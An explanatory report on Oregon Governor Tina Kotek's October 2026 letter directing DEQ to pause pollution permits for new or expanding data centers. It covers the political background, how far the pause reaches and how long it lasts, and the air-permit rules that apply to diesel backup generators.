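# How Oregon Governor Tina Kotek's October 2026 letter paused data center permits

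## Data centers in Oregon and the governor's steps before October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Tina Kotek, the governor of Oregon, told the state's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) to pause air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. Developers cannot build most large data centers without these permits, so reporters described the pause as a moratorium in practice, although neither state law nor Kotek prohibited construction. In July Kotek was still waiting for a committee to advise her on the industry, but by early September she was at a rally outside the state Capitol, backing a statewide halt.

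DEQ issues most of the air and water pollution permits in Oregon. Its staff write limits into those permits, inspect the sites and penalize operators who break the terms. Kotek addressed the October letter to the agency's director, Leah Feldon, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026).

### Data centers and why they came to Oregon

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses the computer servers behind websites, cloud storage and artificial intelligence. The servers run around the clock and turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so they need cooling systems, many of which use water. Diesel generators provide backup power if the grid fails. A hyperscale data center is a very large one, usually owned by a company such as Amazon, Google or Meta. It often draws 100 megawatts or more, as much as tens of thousands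 of homes.

In a July letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026), Oregon's US senators, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, wrote that a large data center can consume up to 5 million gallons of water a day, which they compared to the use by a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people. That figure is a maximum, not a typical amount. The senators were passing on what constituents had told them. People also worried about rising electricity bills, noise from cooling fans, the loss of farmland, and extra pressure on the hydropower system and its endangered salmon.

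Taxes, electricity prices and climate drew the industry to Oregon. The state has no sales tax, which matters to companies that buy thousands of servers and replace them every few years. Electricity is relatively cheap, and local governments offer generous property tax breaks, as Nanguneri explained in *Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan* (2026). The mild climate also makes cooling cheaper because the outside air is cool.

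Many of the tax breaks come through enterprise zones, which Oregon has had since the 1980s. A company that makes an industrial investment in a zone and creates jobs can avoid property tax on the investment for five to ten years, depending on the location. Data centers fit the investment side of the program well because their buildings and equipment are so expensive. Nanguneri put the value of data centers' tax breaks at more than $400 million in 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine put it at more than $450 million a year in *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026).

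DEQ counted 39 data center campuses with permits at the end of July 2026, according to the agency's slides, *Data Center Air Quality Permitting* (Loyd, 2026). Sixteen are in Hillsboro, a suburb west of Portland, and another sixteen are around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla, near the Columbia River in eastern Oregon. Bend and Prineville, in central Oregon, have four between them, and The Dalles, also on the Columbia, has three.

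News reports often give much larger numbers. *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center* (Dake, 2026) reports approximately 130 facilities, and KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026) reports "more than 120". These totals probably count buildings, while DEQ counts campuses. One of the agency's slides shows a campus with four data center buildings, and 130 buildings across 39 campuses would average a little over three each. DEQ also counts only sites that hold its permits, so its count would leave out a small server facility without one.

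Backup generators are a rough measure of how fast the industry has grown, because operators with more servers to protect generally install more generators. By Loyd's figures, the total capacity of backup generators at Oregon data centers rose from 776 megawatts in 2017 to 5,881 in 2025, more than seven times as much.

Amazon has a heavy presence in Umatilla and Morrow counties, in the east, and Google has a major one in The Dalles. New data centers often meet less resistance from local governments in rural Oregon than elsewhere in the state, KLCC noted. Hillsboro, by contrast, would become the first Oregon city to declare a moratorium.

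### From an advisory committee to a pause on state land

Kotek's main measure on data centers before 2026 was the POWER Act, which she signed in 2025. It requires the state's largest electric utilities to put data centers in a separate rate class, so that data centers pay for the new power lines and generation they need. In *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, the Oregon Governor's Office credits the law with a 29% rise in rates for data centers served by Portland General Electric and with lower rates for the utility's other customers.

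In January 2026 Kotek set up the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee to recommend policies that would help Oregon gain economically from data centers while keeping utility costs, infrastructure upgrades and environmental effects sustainable. The seven-member committee is co-chaired by Margaret Hoffman, of the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, and Michael Jung, an energy and climate policy specialist. The other members are two university teachers, the director of a business group on climate, a partner at an investment firm, and Dan Dorran, who chairs the county commission in Umatilla County. Umatilla County later challenged the permit pause in court.

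The committee fell behind its first timetable. By June it had held four meetings and two listening sessions, and Davis Wright Tremaine expected it to deliberate on a draft report on 31 July and publish the final version in October. But the preliminary report didn't come out until mid-September, and Kotek's office moved the date for final recommendations to the end of the year. Kotek wanted those recommendations for a bill she planned to introduce in the 2027 legislative session. She sent her October letter before the committee had finished.

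The legislature took the first restrictive step of the year with House Bill 4084, which took effect on 5 June and made new data centers ineligible for the enterprise zone tax break. The bar lasts until 90 days after the 2027 session adjourns, which could mean the fall of 2027 or later. Data centers that already receive the break keep it, as do projects in planning or construction that were approved before the change. New data centers can still apply to the Strategic Investment Program, a separate property tax incentive. The bill made some future projects more expensive, but it gave no state agency the power to stop them.

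Local opposition grew in late July. On 27 July the Hillsboro City Council approved a 120-day moratorium on new land-use applications for data centers. That same week residents of Salem, the state capital, learned that California developers planned a $5 billion data center in their city, and they voiced their anger at a city council meeting. The state owned part of the site, about 32 acres at the Mill Creek Corporate Center in southeast Salem, and on 30 July Kotek announced that she was cancelling the sale of that land. Dake, reporting for Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB), cautioned that it was unclear whether Kotek could kill the project, or even whether her announcement fully cancelled the land deal. Kotek was acting for the state as a seller of land, which gave her no power over developers who bought from someone else.

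On 4 August Democratic lawmakers proposed a three-year moratorium on new large data centers, which they planned to bring to the 2027 session. Baumhardt (2026) reported in *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon* that proposals for a pause had appeared in 15 other states within the past year. Kotek took a narrower position on 7 August, endorsing moratoriums that cities and counties set for themselves, to last until she could review the committee's findings and the legislature could consider a new law. The Oregon Governor's Office noted in *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development* that the state had no authority to impose its own moratorium.

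A month later, on 8 September, Kotek directed every state agency to pause requests from data center projects to use or buy state property. This state land pause covers sales, transfers, leases, rentals and land-use permits, as well as easements and rights-of-way, which are the permissions a developer needs to run something like a power line, pipe or road across someone else's land. It applies only to requests that agencies had not yet approved, and it runs through 1 July 2027 unless the governor's office or the legislature takes statewide action before then. Kotek's office also asked agencies to report by 14 September if they had halted work on a proposal.

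It was unclear at the time how many projects this would affect. A developer who already owned a site and didn't need state land to connect it to roads, water or power could continue as before. Sierra reported in *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026) that local officials in eastern Oregon, where much of the building was happening, thought Kotek's push was unlikely to slow expansion there.

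Kotek also appeared that day at a rally outside the Capitol in Salem, where roughly 100 people demanded a three-year pause on new data centers on behalf of a coalition of environmental, public health, farm and social advocacy groups. Kotek told them that she supported a moratorium until Oregon could make sure that development happened "on our terms", and she urged the legislature to act in 2027. She did not endorse a pause as long or as broad as the demonstrators wanted, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Kotek Pauses Data Centers on State Land* (2026). Her support for a moratorium was still a clear change, because she had previously said that she would wait for the advisory committee before deciding what statewide policy to support.

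### The race for governor

During this period, Kotek, a Democrat, was seeking a second four-year term against Christine Drazan, a Republican state senator from Canby. Data centers had already played a part in the defeat of one Democratic incumbent. Janeen Sollman, a state senator from Hillsboro, lost her primary to Myrna Muñoz, a newcomer who had made the backlash against data centers a key part of her campaign.

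Around the start of September, Drazan attacked Kotek over tax breaks in an ad suggesting that Kotek had "rolled out the red carpet for data centers". Kotek's record gave the claim some support. In 2012, as a state representative, she voted for a bill that limited the property tax of data center companies in enterprise zones to the value of their physical assets, leaving out the value of their brand or network. In the 2026 session, she at first backed a package that would have widened access to enterprise zones, but after a public backlash she supported the version that excluded new data centers.

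Kotek responded by pointing to Drazan's record. Drazan had voted against the POWER Act and opposed a proposal to remove from Oregon's tax code a federal provision that lets data centers and other businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. On 25 August Drazan said that she would not roll back the existing tax breaks, and Nanguneri reported that she opposed an "arbitrary moratorium", though she supported communities that chose to turn data centers away. Two weeks later the two candidates announced within hours of each other that they supported a moratorium, according to OPB's *Why data centers are suddenly in the middle of Oregon governor's race* (2026).

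The polling helps to explain why both of them moved. DHM Research, an Oregon firm, surveyed 600 registered voters between 23 and 28 July, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. In DHM Research's *Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026), 71% had a negative impression of data centers, and 49% a very negative one. The firm asked whether people supported or opposed a list of policies, one of which was "Place a temporary halt on new AI data center construction." Of those surveyed, 66% were in favor, most of them strongly, and 25% were against. Tax breaks to attract AI data centers did even worse than the halt did well, with 73% opposed. (The KLCC story gives support for a moratorium as 36%, which does not match DHM's own tables and looks like a slip.)

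The question is an imperfect guide to opinion on Kotek's later permit pause. It referred to AI data centers, whereas the pause covers data centers in general, and it did not specify how long a halt would last. It also did not mention jobs or local tax revenue, which matter a good deal in the eastern counties. Still, the 41-point margin is too wide for wording alone to explain.

DHM also asked voters which party was more likely to take each position. Voters associated a temporary halt with Democrats by 58% to 17%, and the tax breaks with Republicans by 59% to 18%. Drazan's ad therefore contradicted what most voters assumed about the two parties, while Kotek's September announcement matched it.

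In September, DHM ran a larger poll for OPB (2026), with 915 likely voters and a margin of error of 3.24 points. Nearly two-thirds favored a temporary ban on new data centers, close to the July result. In the governor's race, Drazan had 46% and Kotek 44%, with 8% undecided. The gap shrank to one point when pollsters pressed undecided voters to say which way they leaned. Kotek was weak among people who might normally vote for her. In the three counties around Portland, she had 54%, compared with roughly 61% in the 2022 election.

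Kotek therefore had an electoral reason to take a harder line, but Drazan had also publicly supported a moratorium, so it is hard to say how many votes the issue could still change. Amazon was also active, and OPB's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026) described a "massive influx of money" to political candidates and rural communities. On 7 October, Kotek and Drazan clashed over data centers in a televised debate in Medford, which Merison covered in *Tina Kotek and Christine Drazan clash over data centers in Medford debate* (2026). Two polls reported the next day were the first public ones of the campaign to show Kotek leading, according to OPB's *2 new polls suggest Kotek may lead in Oregon governor's race* (2026). She sent her letter to DEQ on 9 October.

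## What the letter orders and how long the pause lasts

In the letter, Kotek told DEQ to pause air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers. She also told it to stop work on requests from cities and counties to renew or change their own wastewater permits so that they could serve data centers. OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) reported both instructions and quoted Kotek calling the measure a "time limited pause".

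### What DEQ must pause

The letter's first instruction covers four kinds of permit, according to McNamara's *Amazon Says Thousands of Oregon Jobs Are on the Line* (2026). Two are for air pollution. The Air Contaminant Discharge Permit is a state permit that data centers need for their backup generators. The Title V permit, named after a part of the federal Clean Air Act, is for the largest emitters.

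The other two permits are for wastewater. A company that discharges to a river or other surface water needs a permit under the Clean Water Act's National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES). A company that discharges treated wastewater to land needs Oregon's Water Pollution Control Facility (WPCF) permit.

McNamara describes the pause as covering permits for "construction and/or operation", so a developer could not avoid it by constructing the building first and applying for permission to run the equipment later. The pause also covers expansions, and companies often enlarge a campus one building at a time. McNamara lists permit types only for new facilities, but begins the same article by describing a pause for "new or expanded data centers". OPB and The Corvallis Advocate, which reprinted a story from the Oregon Capital Chronicle, also include expansions.

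The second instruction prevents developers from getting around the pause by leaving the application to a city. Some data centers send their used cooling water into a city's sewers and hold no discharge permit of their own. The city's treatment plant cleans the water and releases it under the city's permit. If a new data center would add more water than that permit allows, or water of a different quality, the city has to ask DEQ to change the terms.

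A city that renews its permit for reasons unrelated to data centers should be unaffected. Kotek's instruction, as OPB reported it, may or may not cover a renewal for a city plant that already treats data center wastewater along with household sewage, depending on how DEQ interprets the purpose of the renewal.

### A reply to an update from DEQ

DEQ sent Kotek an update on its air permitting process on 6 October, and she replied with her letter three days later. OPB posted the update under the file name "DEQPermittingImprovements", so the agency seems to have been describing how it could improve that process. Kotek told it to stop approving data center permits, for water as well as air.

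The letter is addressed to a single agency director and is neither an executive order nor a rule. An executive order is a formal document that the governor signs, numbers and publishes. A rule has the force of law, and a state agency normally has to give notice and take public comments before adopting one. Kotek did issue an executive order that week, on 13 October, directing state agencies to look for ways to reduce health care costs. Umatilla's city and county governments later argued in court that she had suspended data center permitting without changing any DEQ rule.

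News outlets have used different verbs for what Kotek did. DCD, a data center trade publication, ran the headline *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*, which suggests that Feldon could have declined. OPB wrote that Kotek "directed" the agency, and The Corvallis Advocate used "ordering". Kotek's own office later said "directed", which is probably the best choice. "Asked" is too weak, since DEQ has treated the instruction as binding. "Ordered" describes the effect accurately, but readers could easily confuse the letter with an executive order.

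Kotek did not announce the letter. It became public on Tuesday 13 October, when Oregon Rural Action, a nonprofit based in La Grande in northeast Oregon, shared the news by email. The group wants a three-year statewide moratorium, so it had an interest in publicizing the letter. OPB obtained the exchange between Kotek and Feldon from the governor's office, so the letter's authenticity doesn't depend on the group's account.

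The final debate between Kotek and Drazan took place that same evening. In the days before the debate, Kotek had used her official channels to highlight her support for immigrant communities and her health care order, The Corvallis Advocate reported. For more than two months, she had also declined the Capital Chronicle's repeated requests to discuss the data center industry. Her silence is a little surprising, since her voters favored a halt by a wide margin. She may have planned to announce the pause later or wanted to avoid a fight with Amazon and the eastern counties so close to an election. Coverage of the letter includes no explanation from her for the silence.

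Shannon Kellogg, a vice president of Amazon Web Services, complained that Kotek had acted "without meaningful stakeholder engagement". Officials in eastern and central Oregon told reporters they felt blindsided, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026).

### "All" permits or "certain" permits

The first reports said the pause applied to "all" air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers. By 22 October, Kotek's office was describing it more narrowly, telling OPB that she had directed DEQ to pause "certain air and water permits within the agency's administrative authority".

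The two versions may describe the same pause. McNamara lists four permits, but DEQ also issues others, such as permits for handling waste. If Kotek paused all four for data centers, she still paused only some of the permits that DEQ issues.

The governor's office may also have been guarding against a lawsuit. Two days before OPB published the statement, the Umatilla City Council had declared an emergency over the pause, and councilors hoped to use the declaration to win a reversal or to support further legal action. If Kotek expected a lawsuit, she had reason to present her decision as managing an agency's existing work. The phrase would also leave her office room to exempt some permits later. But when a DEQ spokesperson described in November how the agency was applying the pause, the spokesperson mentioned no exemption for any type of permit. On that evidence, "all" is still the better description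 of what DEQ is doing with the air and water permits on the list.

### Where DEQ stops work

When the letter became public, it was unclear how DEQ would carry it out. Kaleb Lay, director of policy and research at Oregon Rural Action, told OPB that data center development would pause until the legislature could act, "assuming it is implemented the way we think it will be". A pause could have meant that DEQ refused new applications, or that staff set aside all pending ones until July.

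DEQ spokesperson Antony Sparrow explained in OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026) that staff keep working on a draft permit until it reaches the public comment stage, then stop to follow the governor's order.

In the usual process, a company applies for a permit and DEQ checks that the application is complete. Staff then study the expected pollution, decide what limits and monitoring to require, and write a draft permit. DEQ publishes the draft so that neighbors, advocacy groups and the company can comment, sometimes at a hearing. After considering the comments, the agency changes the draft if necessary and issues or refuses the permit.

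Much of the technical work comes before publication, and DEQ is still doing it. The agency has stopped the later steps, when the public can respond and the company can get a decision. No project can receive a permit during the pause, but some will be much further along in July 2027 than they were in October 2026.

DEQ's practice of drafting permits but not issuing them fits Kotek's instruction to pause permits for data centers. It fits less well with her instruction to stop processing applications for cities and counties, since processing would seem to include drafting. Sparrow did not describe a separate procedure for those requests, so DEQ either keeps drafting those permits too or stops work on them earlier than his general account suggests.

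### The end date and the real delay

The pause lasts until 1 July 2027, 265 days after Kotek sent the letter. She said she wanted the time to "evaluate and digest" the advisory committee's recommendations and to leave room for reforms that the legislature might consider in 2027 "with my support".

The end date closely fits the second reason. The 2027 session begins on 19 January, and Oregon's constitution limits sessions in odd-numbered years to 160 days unless two-thirds of each chamber votes for an extension. Lawmakers would have to finish by 27 June, four days before both this pause and the state land pause end.

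Few projects will lose the full 265 days, because DEQ keeps drafting permits during the pause and a project starts to lose time only when its draft is ready for public comment. A permit already at that stage on 9 October would lose all 265 days. A draft finished on 1 January 2027 would wait 181 days, and one finished on 1 April would wait 91. An application that still needed drafting in July would lose no time at DEQ.

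The number of projects in each group depends on how long DEQ normally takes. Large or complicated permits can be slow even without a pause. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, a state has up to 18 months to decide on a complete application for a Title V permit. If a company had applied on the day of the letter and DEQ had used all of that time, the decision would have come in April 2028, and the pause might not have delayed it. Simpler permits tend to move faster, so their drafts are more likely to be finished before July and then have to wait. If DEQ drafts permits faster this winter, they would mostly just wait longer at the comment stage.

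Kotek's letter was about pollution permits, so during the pause developers can still design their buildings, negotiate for electricity and seek land-use approval where the local government allows it. If one of those steps would have taken until the summer anyway, the wait for a permit does not delay the project.

For other projects the delay will last beyond 1 July. A draft that DEQ has held back still has to go through public comment, which takes at least 30 days for an NPDES permit under federal rules. Such a project could not have its permit before the end of July, even if DEQ published the draft on the first possible day and nobody objected. DEQ may also have many drafts to publish at once, with the same staff running the hearings and answering the comments.

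If the legislature sets new standards for generators or wastewater, permits could take longer because DEQ may have to rewrite drafts it prepared under the old ones. Some companies may wait for the new law before spending more on an application. Others may miss a construction season or lose a contract that depended on a date. The total delay for these companies could then be much longer than 265 days, although DEQ would be responsible for only part of it.

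### The election and the governor's power to change the date

Kotek created the pause with a letter and could presumably shorten or extend it with another. The 3 November election also mattered to how long the pause would last, because a new governor could have withdrawn the instruction in January. Drazan had also endorsed a moratorium, so the risk to the pause was smaller than in an ordinary contest between the parties, but she had not committed to Kotek's version.

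The Associated Press' *Democrat Tina Kotek wins reelection for governor in Oregon* (2026) reported Kotek's win early in the morning after the election. By 6 November, with most votes counted, she led by more than 8 percentage points, according to OPB's *‘I’m back to work’* (2026). If that margin held, it would be the strongest result for a candidate for governor of Oregon in decades. She had trailed by two points in a September poll. Data centers were one issue among many in the campaign, so the result doesn't show how many people voted for her because of the permit pause.

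At her first press conference after the election, Kotek discussed what should follow the pause and called on the legislature to pass a bill on data center "oversight and standards in the first 60 days of session", or by about 20 March. She also said she would press lawmakers for progress month by month and would not "stand back and wait". In OPB's account, she did not offer to lift the pause early or propose extending it.

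Kotek's timetable allows the pause to end early. If the legislature passed a bill in March that took effect at once, the reforms she had been waiting for would be in place more than three months before 1 July. But she might keep the pause going while DEQ worked out how to apply the new standards.

### The committee's final recommendations

One of Kotek's two reasons for the pause is now weaker. The advisory committee missed the October 2026 deadline given in *Governor Kotek Convenes Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee*, from the Oregon Governor's Office, and the public still had two weeks to comment on its preliminary report when Kotek wrote to Feldon. The committee submitted its final report on 2 December, according to the State of Oregon's *Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee* page. Kotek therefore has almost seven months to study the recommendations before the pause ends.

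The committee proposes to let the industry keep building in Oregon on stricter terms. McNamara (2026) reports in *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half* that the proposal would halve tax incentives for future data centers and limit how long those incentives last. Local governments could still offer some tax breaks to bargain for community benefits. A company with a tax break would also pay a school support fee equal to 30% of the property tax it would otherwise owe.

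Several of the committee's proposals aim to reduce secrecy. The committee wants to prohibit public bodies from signing nondisclosure agreements that hide a project's effects on public resources. Developers would have to name their ultimate parent company in permit applications, land-use filings and requests for tax incentives. They would also have to report each month how much water they take in, consume and return as wastewater. The committee also proposes a public dashboard and a new state data center office, funded by the industry, to oversee the sector.

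Other proposals bear more directly on the permits DEQ has paused. According to Focal News' *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026), the committee called for operators to phase out diesel backup generators, for new data centers to run on clean energy, and for existing ones to switch within four years. It also proposed keeping data centers off high-value farmland and creating a 1,500-foot review zone around homes and schools. If the legislature adopted the generator proposal, developers might have to redesign the equipment for which they are now seeking air permits.

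Margaret Hoffman, the committee's co-chair, told Focal News that Oregon should tell companies what standards "they will need to meet in order to develop in our state". Her comment supports replacing the pause with permanent conditions more than extending it. But the committee can only advise, and McNamara notes that the report does not change tax law or put any disclosure rule into force.

### What the legislature or a court could do

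The legislature could end the pause by passing standards and telling DEQ to resume, or it could pass a law turning the pause into a longer moratorium. Kotek told the September rally that she wanted legislators to pass a statewide moratorium in the 2027 session, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026). By late November, more than a dozen legislators had made proposals ranging from higher taxes to a three-year moratorium, but Kotek had not published her own plan, according to Focal News' *Oregon Lawmakers Drown Data Center Debate* (2026). Her post-election remarks about oversight and standards are closer to the committee's approach than to a three-year halt.

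Under Oregon's constitution, most laws take effect 90 days after the legislative session ends. If lawmakers adjourned on 27 June, an ordinary data center law would not take effect until late September, nearly three months after the pause is due to expire. Unless Kotek extended the pause, DEQ would spend the summer processing applications under the old law. Lawmakers can make a bill take effect sooner by declaring an emergency in it. The constitution bars such declarations in bills that regulate taxes or tax exemptions, so lawmakers would have to put any urgent permit standards in a separate bill from the cut in tax breaks.

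House Bill 4084's restriction on enterprise zone tax breaks avoids that gap because it lasts until 90 days after the session adjourns, which is about when new tax laws normally take effect. If lawmakers adjourned on 27 June, the restriction would end around 25 September, 86 days after the permit pause ends. A company's application could therefore start moving again in July while the company still couldn't get the tax break. The restriction would expire before the pause only if lawmakers adjourned before 2 April, and sessions in odd-numbered years usually run into June.

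A court could act sooner than any of them. In a petition dated 11 November, the City of Umatilla and Umatilla County asked a circuit court judge to order DEQ to resume processing data center permits. If the judge agrees, DEQ might have to publish its finished drafts for comment well before July, although the state could appeal and ask to keep the pause in place during the appeal.

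## Air permits: why backup generators give the state a veto

Data centers in Oregon need air permits because of their diesel backup generators. They normally run on electricity from the grid and burn almost no fuel. In a power failure, batteries take over first, but they last only about 10 minutes, Ehrlich reported in *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon’s air quality* (2026). Operators then start dozens of generators, sometimes hundreds, each about the size of a train car. The exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog, and fine soot that can enter the bloodstream.

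Hospitals and grocery stores have backup generators too, but they need far fewer than data centers do. The generators at OHSU, Oregon's public academic hospital system, can produce 18 megawatts. Amazon's 14 data centers around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla have generators rated at about 3,700 megawatts, more than 200 times as much.

Oregon's data centers had 2,482 large generators with a total capacity of 6,328 megawatts by July 2026, according to Loyd. In 2012, total capacity was 135 megawatts. The generators average about 2.5 megawatts each, and the 39 campuses average 64 generators each.

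### How many generators trigger the permit

Starting in the 1990s, DEQ classed emergency generators as "categorically insignificant" and generally left them out of permits. That changed when companies began building data centers with very large numbers of generators. At first, DEQ used a catch-all category for sites that would emit at least 10 tons a year of a major pollutant. It told companies to assume 100 hours of testing a year, the federal maximum. Commenters objected that nobody had reason to test a generator for that long.

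DEQ agreed and replaced the estimate with a simple threshold for total engine power. Its staff set out the calculation in an undated rulemaking memo, Oregon DEQ's *Emergency generators and pumps*. They estimated that a generator needs at least 14 hours of testing a year and doubled that to 28 to be cautious. They also assumed that a diesel engine emits 0.024 pounds of nitrogen oxides for each horsepower-hour. A fleet that emits 10 tons (20,000 pounds) in a year of testing would then have a total rating of

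20,000 ÷ (0.024 × 28) = 29,762 horsepower,

which DEQ rounded to 30,000. That figure is now in Oregon DEQ's *Table 1*, the list of activities that require an air permit. By the memo's own conversion, 30,000 horsepower produces about 19 megawatts of electricity, so around eight generators of average size are enough to trigger the permit. The average Oregon campus has more than eight times that capacity. A small server facility could stay under the threshold, but a hyperscale data center with full diesel backup could not.

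Oregon has several grades of air permit, and data centers hold the Standard Air Contaminant Discharge Permit. DEQ writes each permit for a single site, with limits on each pollutant and rules for testing, monitoring and reporting. Sites that need one include those with the potential to emit 100 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year.

"Potential to emit" means the most that the equipment could release, which is usually far more than it does release. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* suggests assuming that emergency generators run 500 hours a year. On that assumption, a large campus would easily pass 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and become a major source, which needs a federal Title V permit.

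Companies avoid becoming major sources by accepting limits on fuel use or generator hours. A plant that does so is called a synthetic minor source because its equipment could make it a major source, but its permit keeps it under 100 tons a year of each main pollutant. According to Loyd, none of Oregon's permitted data centers is a major source. Kotek also paused Title V permits, but the pause on Standard permits is the one that matters in practice.

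### Whether construction can begin without it

Companies need the permit before they install their generators, not just before they switch them on; otherwise, the pause would be fairly weak. Under Oregon DEQ's *OAR 340-216-0020 Applicability and Jurisdiction*, nobody may "construct, install, establish, develop or operate" a listed source of air pollution without first obtaining the permit. The Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statutes Chapter 468A* (2025) contains a similar prohibition that also covers modifying or enlarging a source.

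Kotek's letter can stop a building project by pausing permits because the law already forbids construction until DEQ issues the permit.

The law is less clear about how much of the construction it covers. The statute defines a source as anything from which, or "by reason of which", pollutants enter the air, and it refers separately to the building where a source stands. A company could argue that only its generators are the source, so it may build the server hall while it waits for the permit. DEQ could answer that the hall is the reason for the generators. A company that built early would risk a dispute with DEQ and might end up with a finished building but no permit for its backup generators.

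The EPA is trying to loosen the equivalent federal restriction. In May 2026 it proposed redefining "begin actual construction" in its preconstruction permit program, which could let companies do more work before they have a permit. The change would not by itself alter Oregon's statute.

Companies expanding a permitted campus can avoid a new permit only for smaller changes, by sending DEQ a written notice before they build, under Oregon DEQ's *OAR 340-210-0230 Notice of Construction and Approval of Plans*. If the state issues no order within 60 days of receiving the plans, the statute allows construction to go ahead unless federal law prohibits it. A company might be able to add a few generators this way during the pause, but not a large building with dozens of them, because it would need a modified permit before raising emissions more than trivially above the site's limits.

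The letter also has a geographic gap because Kotek addressed it only to DEQ. According to EPA, DEQ issues air permits everywhere in Oregon except Lane County, which includes Eugene, where the Lane Regional Air Protection Agency (LRAPA) issues them. LRAPA's *Title 37 Air Contaminant Discharge Permits* (2024) has the same ban on construction without a permit. The gap has probably had little effect so far, since all 39 campuses in DEQ's count are outside Lane County.

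Generating power on site would not help a developer avoid an air permit, because Oregon also requires one for most plants that burn fuel to make electricity. Large batteries would help, since they produce no emissions on site. Umatilla's city manager is helping to plan a battery storage facility of about 1 million square feet that could supply data centers in a blackout, but slow negotiations with state land-use regulators have stalled it.

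### From application to decision

Oregon DEQ's *OAR 340-216-0040* requires a company to list in its application the fuels it will burn and to estimate how much of each pollutant it will emit, with the calculations. DEQ also relies on a finding from the city or county that the project is compatible with local land-use plans, so local government has a say before DEQ decides.

DEQ then sets emission limits for the whole site, in tons per year, and for each generator. The site-wide limits apply to non-emergency running, which is mostly testing and maintenance. Oregon DEQ's *Standard Air Contaminant Discharge Permit* (2025), a template for data centers that install pollution controls, gives 39 tons a year as the standard figure for nitrogen oxides.

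Federal rules separately limit each generator to 100 hours of non-emergency use a year, and most Oregon permits are stricter. Operators typically test a generator for half an hour every two weeks and run a longer load test once a year. Amazon says its generators run for about 12 hours a year.

New sites also go through Cleaner Air Oregon, a state program that has regulated toxic air pollutants since 2018. The company estimates how much of each toxic substance its generators will release and the resulting risk of cancer and other illnesses for people nearby. Under Oregon DEQ guidance, the estimate should include the "black puff" of extra pollution that a cold diesel engine emits when it starts. The assessment leads to limits on how much fuel the site can burn outside emergencies, with an annual limit for long-term risks and a daily limit for the effects of short exposure.

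Since 2021, new sites have also had to show that they will comply with the national air quality standards, which set maximum concentrations of common pollutants in outdoor air. They usually do this with dispersion modeling, which uses weather data, the position of the buildings and the height of the exhaust stacks to predict where the pollution will go. The nitrogen dioxide standard is often the hardest for diesel generators to meet because it applies to concentrations over a single hour. A site with low annual emissions can still exceed it by testing many engines at once. Companies can reduce the predicted concentration by building taller stacks or spreading out the tests.

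DEQ uses the results to write the draft permit. Because a new data center increases the emissions allowed at its site, Oregon DEQ's *OAR 340-216-0066 Standard ACDPs* requires more extensive public notice than for a permit that leaves them unchanged. DEQ now stops work at this stage. A permit lasts up to five years.

### The faster permit for cleaner generators

In 2025 DEQ began offering data centers a streamlined version of the Standard permit. To qualify, a company must fit every generator that backs up its server rooms with equipment that brings emissions from the federal Tier 2 standard down to Tier 4, the cleanest level. Most of the state's existing data centers have Tier 2 engines with no pollution controls.

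The equipment usually has three parts. A selective catalytic reduction system injects urea into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides, a particulate filter traps soot, and an oxidation catalyst reduces carbon monoxide and unburned fuel vapors. A filter with a built-in catalyst can replace the last two.

The filter works as soon as the engine starts, but selective catalytic reduction takes 15 to 20 minutes to warm up, according to Oregon DEQ. It therefore does little for at least half of a half-hour test. For this reason, DEQ set a threshold of 50 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour for the whole site during scheduled testing and maintenance. Below that level, DEQ accepts that the site will meet the one-hour standard and does not require detailed modeling.

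The threshold still forces companies to stagger their tests. A 2.5-megawatt generator at the Tier 2 rate emits about 35 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour at full power. If the controls never warmed up, two generators running for half an hour would emit about 35 pounds in total, but four would emit about 70 and exceed the limit. DEQ gives the example of a site that runs only two engines at a time.

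A streamlined applicant also avoids the most detailed risk assessment normally required under Cleaner Air Oregon. It enters its building heights, stack heights and fuel use into an online DEQ tool, which calculates the daily and annual fuel limits. It must still submit the permit application, the risk assessment from the tool and an emissions inventory for the air quality standards. Oregon DEQ's *Your DEQ Online Submittal Guide* specifies that the company pays no modeling review fee, because there is no modeling to review.

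DEQ had issued no streamlined permits by 31 July 2026, although Loyd reported growing interest. Cost may be one reason. Ehrlich reported that a generator with controls can cost more than $1 million, almost twice as much as a standard one. Amazon told OPB that all the generators at its new data centers will have controls, but did not directly answer a question about replacing the old ones.

The permit pause weakens DEQ's offer because the main reward for installing cleaner generators is a faster decision, which no company can get during the pause.

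### How long generators can run before they reach the limit

Suppose a campus has 40 generators of 2.5 megawatts each, or 100 megawatts in all. The federal Tier 2 standard for engines of this size allows 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour. At full power, the campus would generate 100,000 kilowatt-hours in an hour and emit 640 kilograms of these pollutants, or about 0.7 tons. It would reach 100 tons after about 142 hours, just under six days.

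The result depends heavily on the emission rate. DEQ's memo used an older figure for uncontrolled diesel engines, equivalent to about 14.6 grams per kilowatt-hour, but pollution controls can cut emissions by about 90%.

| Generators | Grams per kilowatt-hour | Tons per hour | Hours to reach 100 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older uncontrolled rate | 14.6 | 1.6 | 62 |
| Tier 2 standard | 6.4 | 0.7 | 142 |
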